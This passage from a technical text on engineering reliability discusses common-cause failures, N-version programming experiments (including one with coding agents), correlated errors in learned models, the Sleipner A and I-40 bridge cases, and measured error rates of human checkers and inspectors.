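Adding a third channel only reduces the result from 0.108 to 0.100 percent, and no number of channels can bring it below bm. Redundancy can therefore improve on a single channel by a factor of at most 1/b, which is ten in this example. To do better, the engineer has to make each channel more reliable or reduce b, for example by using separate power supplies, data routes and makes of sensor.

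Engineers estimate b from failure records or from how well they have separated the channels. Records from ordinary days can lead them to underestimate b for a warning system, because an earthquake or a flood can cut the power to every station in a valley just when the system has to detect the event.

### The false ShakeAlert warning of December 2025

On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert, the earthquake warning system run by the US Geological Survey (USGS), issued an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, but no earthquake had occurred. The alert went out through the federal emergency alert system, the MyShake app and phone operating systems. In a letter to USGS, Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues (2025), all members of Congress, wrote that it reached people hundreds of miles away, including in the San Francisco Bay Area, and asked why several stations would report shaking that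 never happened.

USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) reports a preliminary finding that ShakeAlert misinterpreted data from five seismometers near the California-Nevada border.

| Stations | Cause of the false reading |
|---|---|
| Three | Malfunctioning communications between Reno and the ShakeAlert processing centres |
| One | A faulty seismometer |
| One | Local noise in a city |

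City stations often trigger on noise, though rarely on noise strong enough to cause concern. ShakeAlert's software has safeguards against such signals, but USGS found them insufficient.

Three of the five stations that appeared to confirm the earthquake shared a data link, so three separate faults could have produced all five readings. Suppose each fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a false reading in any given minute. Five independent stations would all give false readings in the same minute about once in 1.9 billion years. With the shared link, only three faults have to coincide, which would happen about once in 1,900 years. A network with several hundred such groups of stations would produce a false alert every few years.

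One remedy is to count stations that share a link as a single vote. The five readings would then have counted as three, which would have stopped the alert under any rule that required four. But in remote areas where every station uses the same link, counting them this way would delay or prevent real warnings. USGS plans to change how the software recognises false triggers, and says detection must stay extremely fast.

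ShakeAlert's main algorithms are hand-built, so this false alert does not show how often learned models err. But a learned model given the same five false readings would have had the same problem. In Türkiye, a shared weakness in the phones contributed to a missed event instead of a false alarm.

### Why separately built programs fail together

Channels that share no equipment can also fail together. Computer scientists studied this problem in N-version programming, in which several teams write a program to the same specification and the system takes the majority answer. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that the programs fail independently only if every input is equally difficult.

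Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on input x. A program chosen at random fails with a probability equal to the average of θ over all inputs. Two programs chosen at random both fail on input x with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs

probability that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term on the right is the estimate for independent failures. The variance measures how much the inputs differ in difficulty. It cannot be negative, so joint failures are on average at least as common as the independent estimate, and more common whenever some inputs are harder than others.

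Suppose 1 percent of inputs defeat half of all programs, and the other 99 percent defeat one in a thousand.

- One program fails on 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 of the inputs, or 0.6 percent.
- If two programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.006², or 0.0036 percent.
- In fact both fail on 0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.001², or 0.25 percent.

The two programs fail together about 70 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, even though they share no code or equipment. In the beta-factor model, this corresponds to a beta of about 0.42. Majority voting among three programs reduces the failure rate only from 0.60 to 0.50 percent.

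Eckhardt and Lee also worked through an example with milder differences between inputs, in which no program fails on almost 99 percent of inputs and a tenth of programs fail on the hardest ones. The average program fails on two in 10,000 inputs. Reducing the combined failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs, whereas an estimate that assumes independent failures gives five.

Adding programs to a majority vote can make it less reliable. If an input causes 60 percent of programs to fail, a larger vote is more likely to reach the wrong majority. In one example, the overall failure rate was lowest with seven programs and rose when more were added. These examples use assumed values for the share of programs that fail on each input, because almost no measurements existed in 1985.

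### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The best-known measurement came from Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, in which 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program, part of an imaginary missile defence system, checked a set of radar points against 15 geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

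Each of the 27 programs first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran them all on the same million random inputs and compared each program's 241 outputs per input with those of a trusted reference program. They estimated that the million inputs corresponded to about twenty years of real use.

Six of the programs never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of inputs, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent. However, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. The difference is about 100 standard deviations. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

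About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the computer's rounding. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. The shared failures involved programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, which is the condition in Eckhardt and Lee's theory.

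### The objections and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the student programmers had followed no rigorous development method, that 200 tests were too few, that the program was too small to allow real diversity, and that their own experiments had found few shared errors.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson wrote that they could find no evidence that the experiment cited against them had tested for independence. That experiment had counted identical faults, but a voter's reliability depends on whether programs fail on the same input, which can happen even when their faults differ. Knight and Leveson also compared failure rates with those of other experiments.

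| Experiment | Programs | Inputs | Failure rate, one program | Failure rate, three programs | Independent failures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 1,000,000 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | No |
| NASA | 20 | 921,000 | 0.006 | 0.0002 | No |
| Kelly | 18 | 100 | 0.27 | 0.20 | Not tested |

The students' programs were more reliable than the critics' own, although Kelly may have chosen difficult inputs. The strongest evidence comes from the NASA project described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. The project used a development method close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics took part, but the programs still did not fail independently.

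The table also supports redundancy, since three programs voting together failed about 18 times less often than one in the students' experiment and 30 times less often in NASA's. But if the students' programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply a failure rate of about 0.000001 for three programs, roughly a fortieth of the actual rate. An engineer who relied on that estimate would have been dangerously overconfident, even though voting reduced failures. Knight and Leveson say that their result applies to one problem and does not show that using multiple programs is useless.

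Hatton (1997), as summarised in *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014), later argued for writing several versions of a program because nobody knows how to write a single really good one. His argument assumes that voting still brings a large improvement when each version is already reliable. However, the faults that remain in reliable programs may be the ones the versions share, which would limit what voting gains.

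Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the first 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. Changing the programming language or the AI system did not remove the overlap. Among pairs of programs that were written in different languages and each failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs calculated the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

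Voting among three of these programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. One very poor program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and voting is good at removing that kind of failure. Nearly a third of the possible groups of three still failed, averaging about 416 failures each. A single program with the common fault failed about as often, so voting gave these groups little protection against that fault.

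### Ensembles trained on the same data

Eckhardt and Lee's argument also applies to learned models if training runs take the place of programmers. Then θ(x) is the share of possible training runs that produce a model that fails on x. The models in an ensemble usually share the same training data, inputs and design, and differ only in their random starting points or in the training examples drawn for each. When x is unlike the training data, θ(x) can be close to 1.

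A hundred random forests trained on shear stresses from shallow beams would all overestimate the shear strength of the 4-metre Toronto strip nearly threefold, so averaging them would remove none of the error.

Mixing different types of model gives only limited protection. In the invented slab example, the three models trained on shear stress predicted 1.00, 1.13 and −1.9 megapascals for the deepest slab, but the true value was 0.30. An operator who took the middle prediction, 1.00, would use a value more than three times too high. The useful information is how far apart the predictions are.

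Most of the recent measurements of correlated errors concern language models. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites two studies of these errors. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that polling several answers can be no better than using one and can reinforce shared misconceptions. Turkmen and colleagues found that correlated errors make the gain from majority voting level off. The closest measurement for natural hazards is the comparison of forecasts of record-breaking weather, in which three learned models tended to err on the same events. Correlated errors may have a larger or smaller effect in ensembles of strength or landslide models.

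*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes a measure called redundancy effectiveness, which is the improvement from voting as a share of the improvement expected if failures were independent. Applied to failure rates, it would be about 94 percent for Knight and Leveson's groups of three programs and about 17 percent for the invented example with 1 percent difficult inputs. The 94 percent score is misleading for safety because those groups still failed about forty times as often as independent programs would, so a safety engineer also needs the failure rate that remains after voting.

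Developers can reduce joint failures by improving the models' accuracy on hard inputs. The National Academies describe a promising approach in which developers catalogue the situations a system will meet, then collect enough training data to reach a set accuracy in each one, with stricter targets where errors do more harm. This lowers θ on rare inputs, which reduces its variance and therefore the rate of joint failure. The National Academies also suggest having several teams draw up the requirements independently. Teams that choose their own training data are less likely to leave the same gaps, though the Knight and Leveson experiment shows that separate teams can still overlook the same thing.

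### Different warning algorithms side by side

Earthquake agencies get more diversity by running algorithms that use different properties of the shaking. ShakeAlert's EPIC algorithm treats an earthquake as a single point and estimates its magnitude from the first P waves. FinDer compares the map of strong shaking with templates for ruptures of different lengths, so it can follow a rupture as it grows. A third algorithm estimates magnitude from the largest ground displacement during the shaking, measured by satellite positioning. ShakeAlert combines the available estimates into one.

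The Japan Meteorological Agency uses two methods to predict earthquake shaking. A source-based method works from an estimated magnitude, while a propagation-based method called PLUM predicts the shaking at a place from what stations within about 30 kilometres have already recorded. The agency added PLUM in 2018, after its earlier system had underestimated the shaking around Tokyo in the 2011 Tohoku earthquake.

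The agency bases its warnings on the higher of the two predictions (the "any one of two" rule). This suits very large earthquakes, for which source-based estimates tend to be too low, but either method can now cause a false alarm. All of these algorithms are hand-built.

The earthquake early-warning algorithms EPIC, FinDer and PLUM have different weaknesses, but they all rely on seismometers and often use the same data. A broken data link can cause errors in any algorithm that uses stations that send data through it. Adding satellite positioning receivers reduces common-cause failure more than adding another algorithm that uses the same seismometer readings, provided the receivers send their data by a separate route.

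### Pairing a complex channel with a simple one

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby, specialists in software reliability, proposed a way around the problem of unequal difficulty. They consider a complex channel, A, that will certainly have some faults, and a channel, B, so simple that it may have none. If B has no faults, it will not fail on any input.

When either channel can raise the alarm, the system misses an event only if both fail, and B can fail only if it contains a fault. Therefore

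probability of a miss ≤ probability that A fails × probability that B has a fault.

The probability that A misses an event can be multiplied by the probability that B contains a fault, because any fault in B exists before the event begins and a difficult event cannot make it more likely. The probability that B fails, however, does depend on the event, and a difficult one can defeat both channels. If A misses one event in 1,000 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that B contains a fault, the probability that both miss an event is at most 1 in 100,000, even if a faulty B fails on every event that A misses.

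Engineers could monitor a bridge with both a learned damage score and a separate rule that raises an alarm when a level gauge shows that a pier has sunk by more than 20 millimetres. They can check every line of such a rule, which is not possible for a neural network. The rule would have caught the lowered pier at the Z24 bridge in any weather, but not the cut tendons.

The main limit of the argument is that B can be faultless only with respect to its specification. If the specification covers sinking piers but the danger is a severed tendon, B works as specified and the system still misses the event. The gauge can also break, so the assessor has to estimate its failures separately. The assessor also has to justify the 1 in 100, and somebody too optimistic about A may be too optimistic about B for the same reason. B's false alarms also add to A's. A human checker can serve as a second channel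 too, but nobody could claim that the checker is free of faults.

### Alternative load paths

Redundancy in the structure itself protects people even when every model and sensor has failed. A structure has alternative load paths if the remaining members can carry the load after one breaks.

Suppose a walkway weighing 400 kilonewtons (kN) hangs from four steel rods, each carrying 100 kN. A learned model predicts that each rod can carry 150 kN. If one rod snaps and the load spreads evenly, the other three carry about 133 kN each, so the walkway should stay up. In a real walkway, the nearest rods would take more than their share, and the sudden break would briefly add to the load.

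Now suppose the model's prediction was 25 percent too high and each rod can carry only 120. The undamaged walkway still holds, so nobody notices the error. When one rod snaps, the other three must each carry 133, and they fail too. This is a common-cause failure because the same error affects every rod. Alternative load paths therefore protect well against local damage, such as corrosion or a vehicle impact, but less well against an error in the strength model used for every member. Engineers can reduce their dependence on that model by checking some members with a different method or by load-testing a sample of the rods.

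### Safety margins for model error

A wider safety margin helps with errors that affect every member, as long as they are moderate. The beam from the first section had an average strength of 500 with a standard deviation of 40, and a load effect averaging 310 with a standard deviation of 30. Its reliability index was 3.8. Suppose the strength now comes from a learned model whose errors have a standard deviation of 14 percent of the strength, similar to the best model of concrete shear in the comparison with mechanics-based formulas. That adds an error of 70, so the standard deviation of the margin becomes

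√(40² + 30² + 70²) = 86,

and the index falls to 190/86, or 2.2. The failure probability rises from 7 in 100,000 to about 1.4 percent. To bring the index back to 3.8, the designer has to raise the average strength from 500 to about 754, so the beam must be half as strong again.

The 14 percent figure describes the model's errors on familiar beams, and the calculation assumes that those errors are normally distributed. Neither can safely be assumed to hold for an unfamiliar beam. The 2014 American formula overestimated the strength of the 4-metre Toronto strip by a factor of 3.8, and no designer would quadruple the strength of every slab to guard against an error that large. Designers therefore need a check that catches extreme errors before construction, because margins can absorb only a model's ordinary scatter.

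### A neural network that designs redundant structures

Learned models can also design the load paths. In *Fail-safe topology optimization using artificial neural networks*, Hamann and Kriegesmann (2026) studied flat structures for which a computer decides where to place a limited amount of material. Ordinary optimisation makes the undamaged structure as stiff as possible, which can leave it dependent on a few members. Fail-safe optimisation removes a square patch of material from one location at a time, simulates each damaged structure, and improves the worst case. It produces several load paths but takes about five hours per design.

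The researchers trained a neural network to turn ordinary designs into fail-safe ones, using 12,417 pairs of examples. Its raw designs sometimes had disconnected members or loads with nothing beneath them, so the researchers repaired them with a short conventional optimisation. The whole process took about 46 minutes.

After the worst damage in each test, the median compliance of the network's designs, which is how much they give under load, was 96 percent lower than that of the ordinary designs. It was higher than that of designs from full fail-safe optimisation, by 85 percent when the damage was a square patch and by 9 percent when it was the loss of a whole member or joint. These figures measure stiffness and do not show whether a damaged structure would collapse.

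Some failures do not show in the medians. In about 3.6 percent of the tests, the network's design withstood damage less well than the ordinary design it was meant to improve. Redundancy against one kind of damage may also not protect against another. When a whole member or joint was lost, 5 percent of the designs from the full optimisation did worse than the ordinary ones, partly because the square patches of damage used in the optimisation do not always cut right through a member.

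All of those tests used the same kinds of support as the training data. Hamann and Kriegesmann then tried a structure with a new shape, new supports and four loads of different sizes. The network's design was still better than the ordinary one but much worse than the one from the full optimisation, and the gap grew when they also changed the size of the damage. Both results come from single examples, so they show that performance can fall but not how much it usually falls. Both designs still looked redundant, with plenty of crossing members, so a designer could not have judged their safety by eye.

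The researchers conclude that the method is unsuitable for safety-critical use without careful validation. Training also took so much computing time that the network would have to produce about 15,600 designs before it saved any. Validation takes much less computing time than design, because the full optimisation repeats its damage simulations up to 300 times, while a check of the finished structure runs them only once.

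## Manual verification and its error rates

An engineer can check many of a model's answers by hand. The check is independent only if the engineer works from the drawings and loads and takes nothing from the model. Its value also depends on how often people miss errors. Researchers have measured that rate more thoroughly for bridge inspection than for design.

### What an engineer can check by hand

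Suppose a learned model predicts that a concrete beam can resist a bending moment of 600 kilonewton-metres (kNm). The beam is 300 millimetres wide. Its steel bars have a total area of 1,500 square millimetres and lie 550 millimetres below the top. The steel yields at 500 MPa, and the concrete has a strength of 30 MPa. When the beam bends, the tension in the bars must balance the compression in the concrete near the top.

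1. The bars pull with 1,500 × 500 = 750,000 newtons, or 750 kN.
2. Design codes commonly treat the compressed concrete as a block at 85 percent of its strength. To push back with 750 kN, the block must be 750,000/(0.85 × 30 × 300) = 98 millimetres deep.
3. The push acts at the middle of the block, 49 millimetres below the top, so the two forces are 501 millimetres apart.
4. The bending strength is 750 × 0.501 = 376 kNm.

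The model's prediction is 60 percent too high. An even shorter check also reveals the error. The two forces cannot be more than 550 millimetres apart, so the strength cannot exceed 750 × 0.55, or about 413 kNm, however strong the concrete is. The prediction could be right only if the steel were at least 45 percent stronger than specified.

| Check | How it works on this beam | An error it can expose |
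|---|---|---|
| Units | 750 kN × 501 millimetres gives about 376,000, which is in kilonewton-millimetres | An answer a thousand times too large |
| Order of magnitude | The forces are usually about nine-tenths of the bar depth apart, which gives 371 kNm | A misplaced decimal point or a wild extrapolation |
| Limiting case | With almost no steel, the predicted strength should be very small | A model that returns a typical strength for any unfamiliar beam |
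| Equilibrium | If the beam carries 45 kN per metre over 7 metres, its supports must carry 315 kN in total | A load that the analysis left out |
| Separate calculation | The four steps above | Any error larger than the combined scatter of the two methods |

Hand calculations suit bending because simple mechanics predicts it well. Shear in concrete without stirrups is harder to predict. An engineer who used the 2014 American formula as a check would have approved a dangerously high strength prediction for the 4-metre Toronto strip. Hand calculations, like fallbacks, therefore need a check that the case falls within the range where the method is valid.

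STRUCTURE magazine's *Quick Methods for Finding Errors* (2006) describes interviews in which structural engineers recalled 67 unreasonable results they had found and gave 20 examples of common problems. In 23 of these 87 cases, they found the error by comparing two approaches, such as a hand calculation and a computer result. They used rules of thumb in seven cases and visualisation in five. The interviews covered only errors that somebody caught, so they don't measure how many were missed.

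### The Sleipner A platform

Sleipner A was a gas platform for the North Sea. On 23 August 1991, a crew was lowering its 110-metre concrete base into a Norwegian fjord to prepare it for the deck. A wall failed about 5 metres short of the planned depth, and the base sank within 18 minutes, imploding on the way down. Nobody was injured, but the total loss was about $700 million.

The designers had calculated the forces with a finite-element analysis, which divides a structure into small pieces and solves the equations of mechanics for them. The computer model failed silently, and engineers trusted it, though a simple check could have exposed the failure. The case is not evidence of how often machine-learning models fail, because the program solved equations written by people rather than learning from data.

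The base consisted of 24 large cells. Where the cells met, their walls enclosed small triangular shafts called tricells, which were open at the top and filled with water, so their walls had to resist its pressure. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991), the field operator's investigators found that the analysis gave shear forces in the failed area only 53 percent of the correct values. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, gives the same error as a 47 percent underestimate.

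Two of the engineers who investigated the loss later calculated the depth at which the wall should have failed. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) reports that their first run predicted failure under 62 metres of water; the wall actually failed at about 65. They used another finite-element analysis, with a better theory of cracked concrete, rather than a simple calculation. They also already knew the real failure depth, so the agreement is less impressive than it would be for a blind prediction.

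The simple calculation concerns the shear force. NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), a teaching exercise from an engineering-simulation association, treats the tricell wall as a beam held at both ends. By symmetry, each end must carry half of the water's push, so the shear at the end is

V = pL/2,

where p is the pressure and L is the span, which is 5 metres in the exercise. Under 65 metres of water the pressure is about 650 kN per square metre, so each metre of wall height has an end shear of about 1,600 kN. An analysis that was 47 percent too low would have given about 860. No refinement of the computer model could justify that gap, because equilibrium alone fixes the answer.

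The bending moment is less certain, since it depends on how far the corner of the tricell rotates. The hand formula, pL²/12, gives an upper limit, and the refined analysis in the exercise gave about 88 percent of that limit.

The exercise also shows how such an error can arise. With a coarse mesh of distorted pieces like the designers', an engineer who calculated the shear force from the stress at the middle of a piece got a value 48 percent too low for that point in the wall and 62 percent below the true value at the wall's end. The same program would have given the exact shear on any mesh if the engineer had added up the forces at the corners instead.

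NAFEMS concludes that hand calculation would have been sufficient for the design, which is convincing for the forces but less so for the strength. The wall had to withstand 70 metres of water with a safety factor of 1.5, or 105 metres. Collins and colleagues report that the code formula for shear strength predicted failure at 120 metres, so an engineer with the correct shear force and that formula could still have approved the wall. The operator's investigators also judged that correct forces alone would not have produced a correct design, because the joint needed its own detailed analysis.

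Engineers designed the whole replacement platform by hand, using methods from the slide-rule era, because correcting the software would have taken a long time and the delay in gas production was costing perhaps $1 million a day. By the time the new computer results were ready, the design was finished and most of the structure was already standing. The platform received its deck successfully in April 1993.

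### How well engineers check designs

A check based on mechanics can expose an error only if someone does it and notices the discrepancy. Stewart and Melchers (1989), in *Checking Models in Structural Design*, studied three kinds of checking: self-checking, in which designers reread their own work; independent detailed checking, in which another engineer goes through the calculations; and overview checking, in which another engineer judges the design without redoing or following the calculations. The data on self-checking came from students' examination answers, and the rest came from surveys of practising engineers. They proposed formulas for how detection depends on the size of the error, the time spent checking and the checker's experience, but described the results as preliminary and the data as limited.

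In one of these surveys, *Human Error in Structural Reliability IV*, practising engineers checked a low building frame's wind-load calculations, in which the researchers had planted several errors. The researchers compared detection with each error's size, its effect on the design and the time the checker spent. They concluded that the existing models of checking were too simple.

*Decision Model for Overview Checking of Engineering Designs* reports a survey in which engineers judged whether a design was undersized, correct or oversized. More experienced engineers were no better at correctly judging a design to be safe, although experience seemed to help them choose economical designs. A senior engineer's quick approval of a model's output may therefore be weak protection.

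*Error Control in Member Design* used a computer simulation of the design of a steel rafter and found that checks with an efficiency between 0.6 and 0.9 improved reliability most. Two separate checks were often enough to virtually eliminate failures caused by human error. If efficiency means the share of errors that a check finds, and the two checks miss errors independently, together they miss 16 percent of errors at an efficiency of 0.6 and 1 percent at 0.9. These efficiencies were inputs to the simulation, not measurements of real checkers. Checkers with the same training may also overlook the same mistake, as the students did in the Knight and Leveson experiment.

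Checking also costs money, and *Optimization of Structural Design Checking* calculated how much is worthwhile for the same kind of rafter. The best strategy was thorough self-checking plus an overview, with one independent check added if a failure would be catastrophic. The calculation maximised expected utility and accounted for whether the designer had insurance. A public authority that gives more weight to deaths could reasonably demand more checking.

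None of this work involved learned models, for which only two of the three checking options are available. A checker can't follow a neural network's prediction line by line, as they could a colleague's calculation, so they have to recalculate the answer by another method or settle for an overview.

### How often bridge inspectors miss defects

The largest early study of bridge inspectors came from the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), the US agency responsible for highways. In *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges*, Moore et al. (2001) asked 49 state inspectors to carry out ten inspection tasks on seven bridges in Virginia and Pennsylvania. The inspectors all had the same tools, and observers recorded how they worked.

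In routine inspections, the inspectors rated the condition of each main part of a bridge, and on average the same part received four or five different ratings. A statistical model predicted that only 68 percent of ratings would fall within one point of the average. In-depth inspections, which inspectors carry out at close range to find specific defects, did worse. According to the Federal Highway Administration summary, only 3.9 percent of weld inspections correctly identified crack indications. Only 6 of the 22 teams that surveyed a concrete deck for hidden separation between its layers came within five percentage points of the true extent.

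Campbell, Snyder and colleagues ran a more detailed trial at Purdue University, reported in *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges* (2019). They built a mock bridge about 7.6 metres above the ground, with short pieces of girder and plate hanging from a frame. The painted pieces contained 70 cracks between 13 and 137 millimetres long. Thirty inspectors, most of them from state agencies and private firms, received the same instructions and examined the pieces in the same order from a lift.

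| Inspection | Inspectors | Average share of cracks found |
|---|---|---|
| Painted steel, within arm's reach | 30 | 65% |
| Unpainted weathering steel, within arm's reach | 11 | 11% |
| From the ground | 11 | 4% |

The two lowest figures exaggerate the problem. Rust gradually covered the cracks in the weathering steel, but traffic on a real bridge would keep them open. Some cracks were also impossible to see from the ground. The result for painted steel is more reliable. The best inspector found 60 of the 70 cracks and the worst found 22. The average inspector also reported 90 cracks that did not exist, so about two-thirds of all reports were false. Inspectors who made more false reports did not find more real cracks.

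Inspectors found longer cracks more easily. They found 46 percent of cracks 13 to 25 millimetres long and 91 percent of cracks 127 to 140 millimetres long. Yet all 30 inspectors missed one 83-millimetre crack, and 23 found the shortest crack on the course. Two inspectors who each find 65 percent of cracks would together find 88 percent if their misses were independent. Three of the cracks were missed by all 30 inspectors, so adding inspectors would not have brought the total to 100 percent.

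Each additional year of experience lowered the chance of finding a crack by 0.2 percentage points. Each extra minute spent on the whole course, which took about four hours, raised the chance by 0.06 points, so an extra hour would add about 4 points.

### The Interstate 40 bridge

The Hernando de Soto Bridge carries Interstate 40 across the Mississippi at Memphis. Each of its two main spans is a steel arch. A hollow girder along each side ties the ends of the arch together, as a string holds a bow. The bridge has little redundancy, and engineers would expect the whole span to collapse if one of these tie girders broke.

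On 11 May 2021, contractors inspecting the cables of the I-40 Mississippi River bridge saw that a tie girder had fractured more than halfway through. They called the emergency services, and the authorities closed the bridge within hours. Tudor (2022), in *I-40 Mississippi River Bridge*, gives the reopening date as 2 August and the cost as $10 million.

*I-40 Hernando deSoto Bridge Fracture Investigation* (Santosuosso, McGormley and colleagues, 2021) traced the fracture to two older cracks inside a weld, 171 and 203 millimetres long. One reached almost through the 35-millimetre plate. Both cracks formed when the factory repaired the weld, before the bridge opened in 1973. The investigators' report and UALR Public Radio's *How authorities missed the flaw that nearly brought down the I-40 bridge* (2022) describe repeated missed opportunities to find the damage.

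- In 1982, an ultrasonic test of the same weld found a minor flaw 25 millimetres long but missed both of the larger cracks a few inches away.
- In 2011, the FHWA advised states to test such welds with ultrasound unless they had already done so. Because of the 1982 test, the advice did not require a new one.
- A photograph that a kayaker took in 2016 appears to show the crack from 120 feet below.
- In May 2019, a contractor's drone filmed the crack, but the contractor was inspecting the cables and the upper part of the bridge.
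- The annual close inspections in 2019 and 2020 reported nothing.

A Tennessee official suggested that the 1982 testers scanned too narrow a strip, because the factory repair had made this weld wider than the others. He added that nobody knows for certain. If he is right, the testers had no sign that this weld was unusual.

The Arkansas Department of Transportation's *ARDOT Confirms Failure in Inspection Process and Vows to Increase Redundancies* (2021) blamed one employee, whom the department dismissed. ENR's *Arkansas DOT Rejects Terminated Employee Safety Concerns Over Incomplete Bridge Inspection* reports that he said safety concerns about the inspection equipment had kept him from seeing the fracture. The department later acknowledged that a different inspector had examined the girder in 2018.

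The Purdue results suggest that these misses had a shared cause. If the crack was visible from 2016 and each of the next four annual inspections had an independent 91 percent chance of finding it, the chance that all four would miss it was 0.09⁴, or about 7 in 100,000. The dismissed inspector had been on the team since 2016 and led it in 2019 and 2020, so the annual inspections were not fully independent. The written procedure for inspecting the bridge was also only about 200 words long.

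### Automation bias and rare errors

The inspectors in Memphis made their mistake without relying on a computer's answer. When people check a computer's answer, automation bias can make the check even less reliable. They may fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, or follow its advice despite contradictory evidence.

A working procedure can have the same effect even when the people following it are sceptical. The designers of Sleipner A used software that tested several thousand locations under several hundred combinations of loads and picked out the critical ones for engineers to check by hand. Because the software underestimated the shear and overestimated the strength, it never picked the ends of the tricell walls. An engineer who checked every location on the list would still have missed the error. Engineers who check only the predictions that a learned model flags as doubtful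 can miss errors in the same way. In the test of the concrete surrogate, about half of the designs outside the training ranges were not flagged.

Rarity also makes errors harder to catch. People tend to miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare, partly because they give up sooner. If a model makes one dangerous error in 1,000 designs, an engineer who checks five designs a week will encounter such an error about once every 200 weeks, or about four years.

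This effect probably had little influence on the published detection rates. The Purdue course had 70 cracks in 147 painted pieces, and the inspectors knew it was a test. Most of them told Campbell and colleagues that they had seen very few real fatigue cracks in their careers. The engineers who checked the wind-load calculations also had several errors to find in one short document. Detection rates in everyday work could be lower than in either study, though neither can show by how much.

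If the engineer catches 65 percent of dangerous errors, the average rate in the Purdue trial, and the model makes one such error in every 1,000 designs, then 35 in every 100,000 designs would still contain a dangerous error after the check. That is five times the target failure probability for an ordinary home or office, although a building would fail only if a heavy load also arrived. If a better model made half as many errors and the engineer, who would see them less often, caught only 30 percent, the number remaining would again be 35 in 100,000. An operator who measured only the model's accuracy would see an improvement even though the buildings were no safer.

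### Checking before or after seeing the answer

A checker can calculate an answer before seeing the model's prediction, or see the prediction first and then decide whether it is reasonable. The order matters because most checks involve judgement. An engineer who calculates 376 kNm and then sees that the model predicts 600 kNm has to explain the difference. If the engineer sees the prediction first, they may assume stronger steel or a larger contribution from the floor slab until the hand calculation comes close to 600 kNm.

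The engineers on Sleipner's replacement had to finish the hand design before the computer results arrived, so they followed the safer order out of necessity. The project succeeded, but it is a single case with no controlled comparison. The surveys of design checking do not settle the question either, because their respondents judged calculations or designs that were already in front of them.

Calculating first has a cost besides time. Two methods never agree exactly, so the engineer must decide in advance how large a difference to accept. In David and colleagues' comparison of shear models, the scatter was 14 percent for the best learned model and 16 percent for the best mechanics-based one. If those errors were unrelated, the two predictions would differ from each other with a scatter of about

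√(14² + 16²) = 21 percent.

A tolerance of twice that, 42 percent, would wrongly flag about one sound prediction in twenty. It would also miss most overestimates of 20 percent, so the safety margin has to cover them. If the two models tend to err in the same direction, the engineer can set a narrower tolerance, but agreement between them is then weaker evidence that the prediction is right.

### How much time there is to check

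| Decision | Time available | What a person can check |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake alert | Seconds | Nothing during the event, only the alert rules beforehand and the results afterwards |
| Landslide warning | Hours or days for many slopes, minutes for some | Rain gauges, cracks in the ground and movement on the slope |
| Closing a damaged bridge | Hours | Whether the damage is real, with the full analysis to follow |
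| Approving a design | Weeks | A separate calculation of the critical members |

When waiting is dangerous, the operator can act first and check afterwards. The authorities in Memphis closed their bridge the day the fracture was found, and investigators took about five months to explain it. This works when the precaution is reversible, as a road closure is, but an unnecessary evacuation does more harm.

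Even in design, engineers cannot check everything by hand in a few weeks. Sleipner's software covered several thousand locations and several hundred load cases. With 3,000 locations and 300 load cases, checking all 900,000 combinations by hand at ten minutes each would take 150,000 hours. Engineers therefore have to choose which combinations to check, and they should not rely on the model under test to choose them. They can check the places where they expect the largest forces based on mechanics, such as a long straight wall under full water pressure, and add a random sample.

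Random sampling can find widespread errors but usually misses isolated ones. If one result in 100 is wrong, a checker who recognises every error has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one in a sample of 100. If one result in 1,000 is wrong, the chance is 10 percent.

### Practices meant to improve checking

Seeded errors are mistakes that a supervisor plants in the work to see whether the checker finds them. Both the Purdue trial and the wind-load survey used planted defects. A firm could use the same method to measure how often its own checkers miss errors, and to give them practice with errors they would otherwise rarely see.

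Suppose a supervisor plants 20 errors in a batch of model predictions, and the checker finds 13 of them, or 65 percent, along with 6 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the batch contained about 6/0.65, or 9, real errors, and about 3 remain. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 41 to 85 percent. The estimate will also be too low if the planted errors are obvious and the model's real errors are subtle. The supervisor must remove every planted error before anyone uses the predictions to build something.

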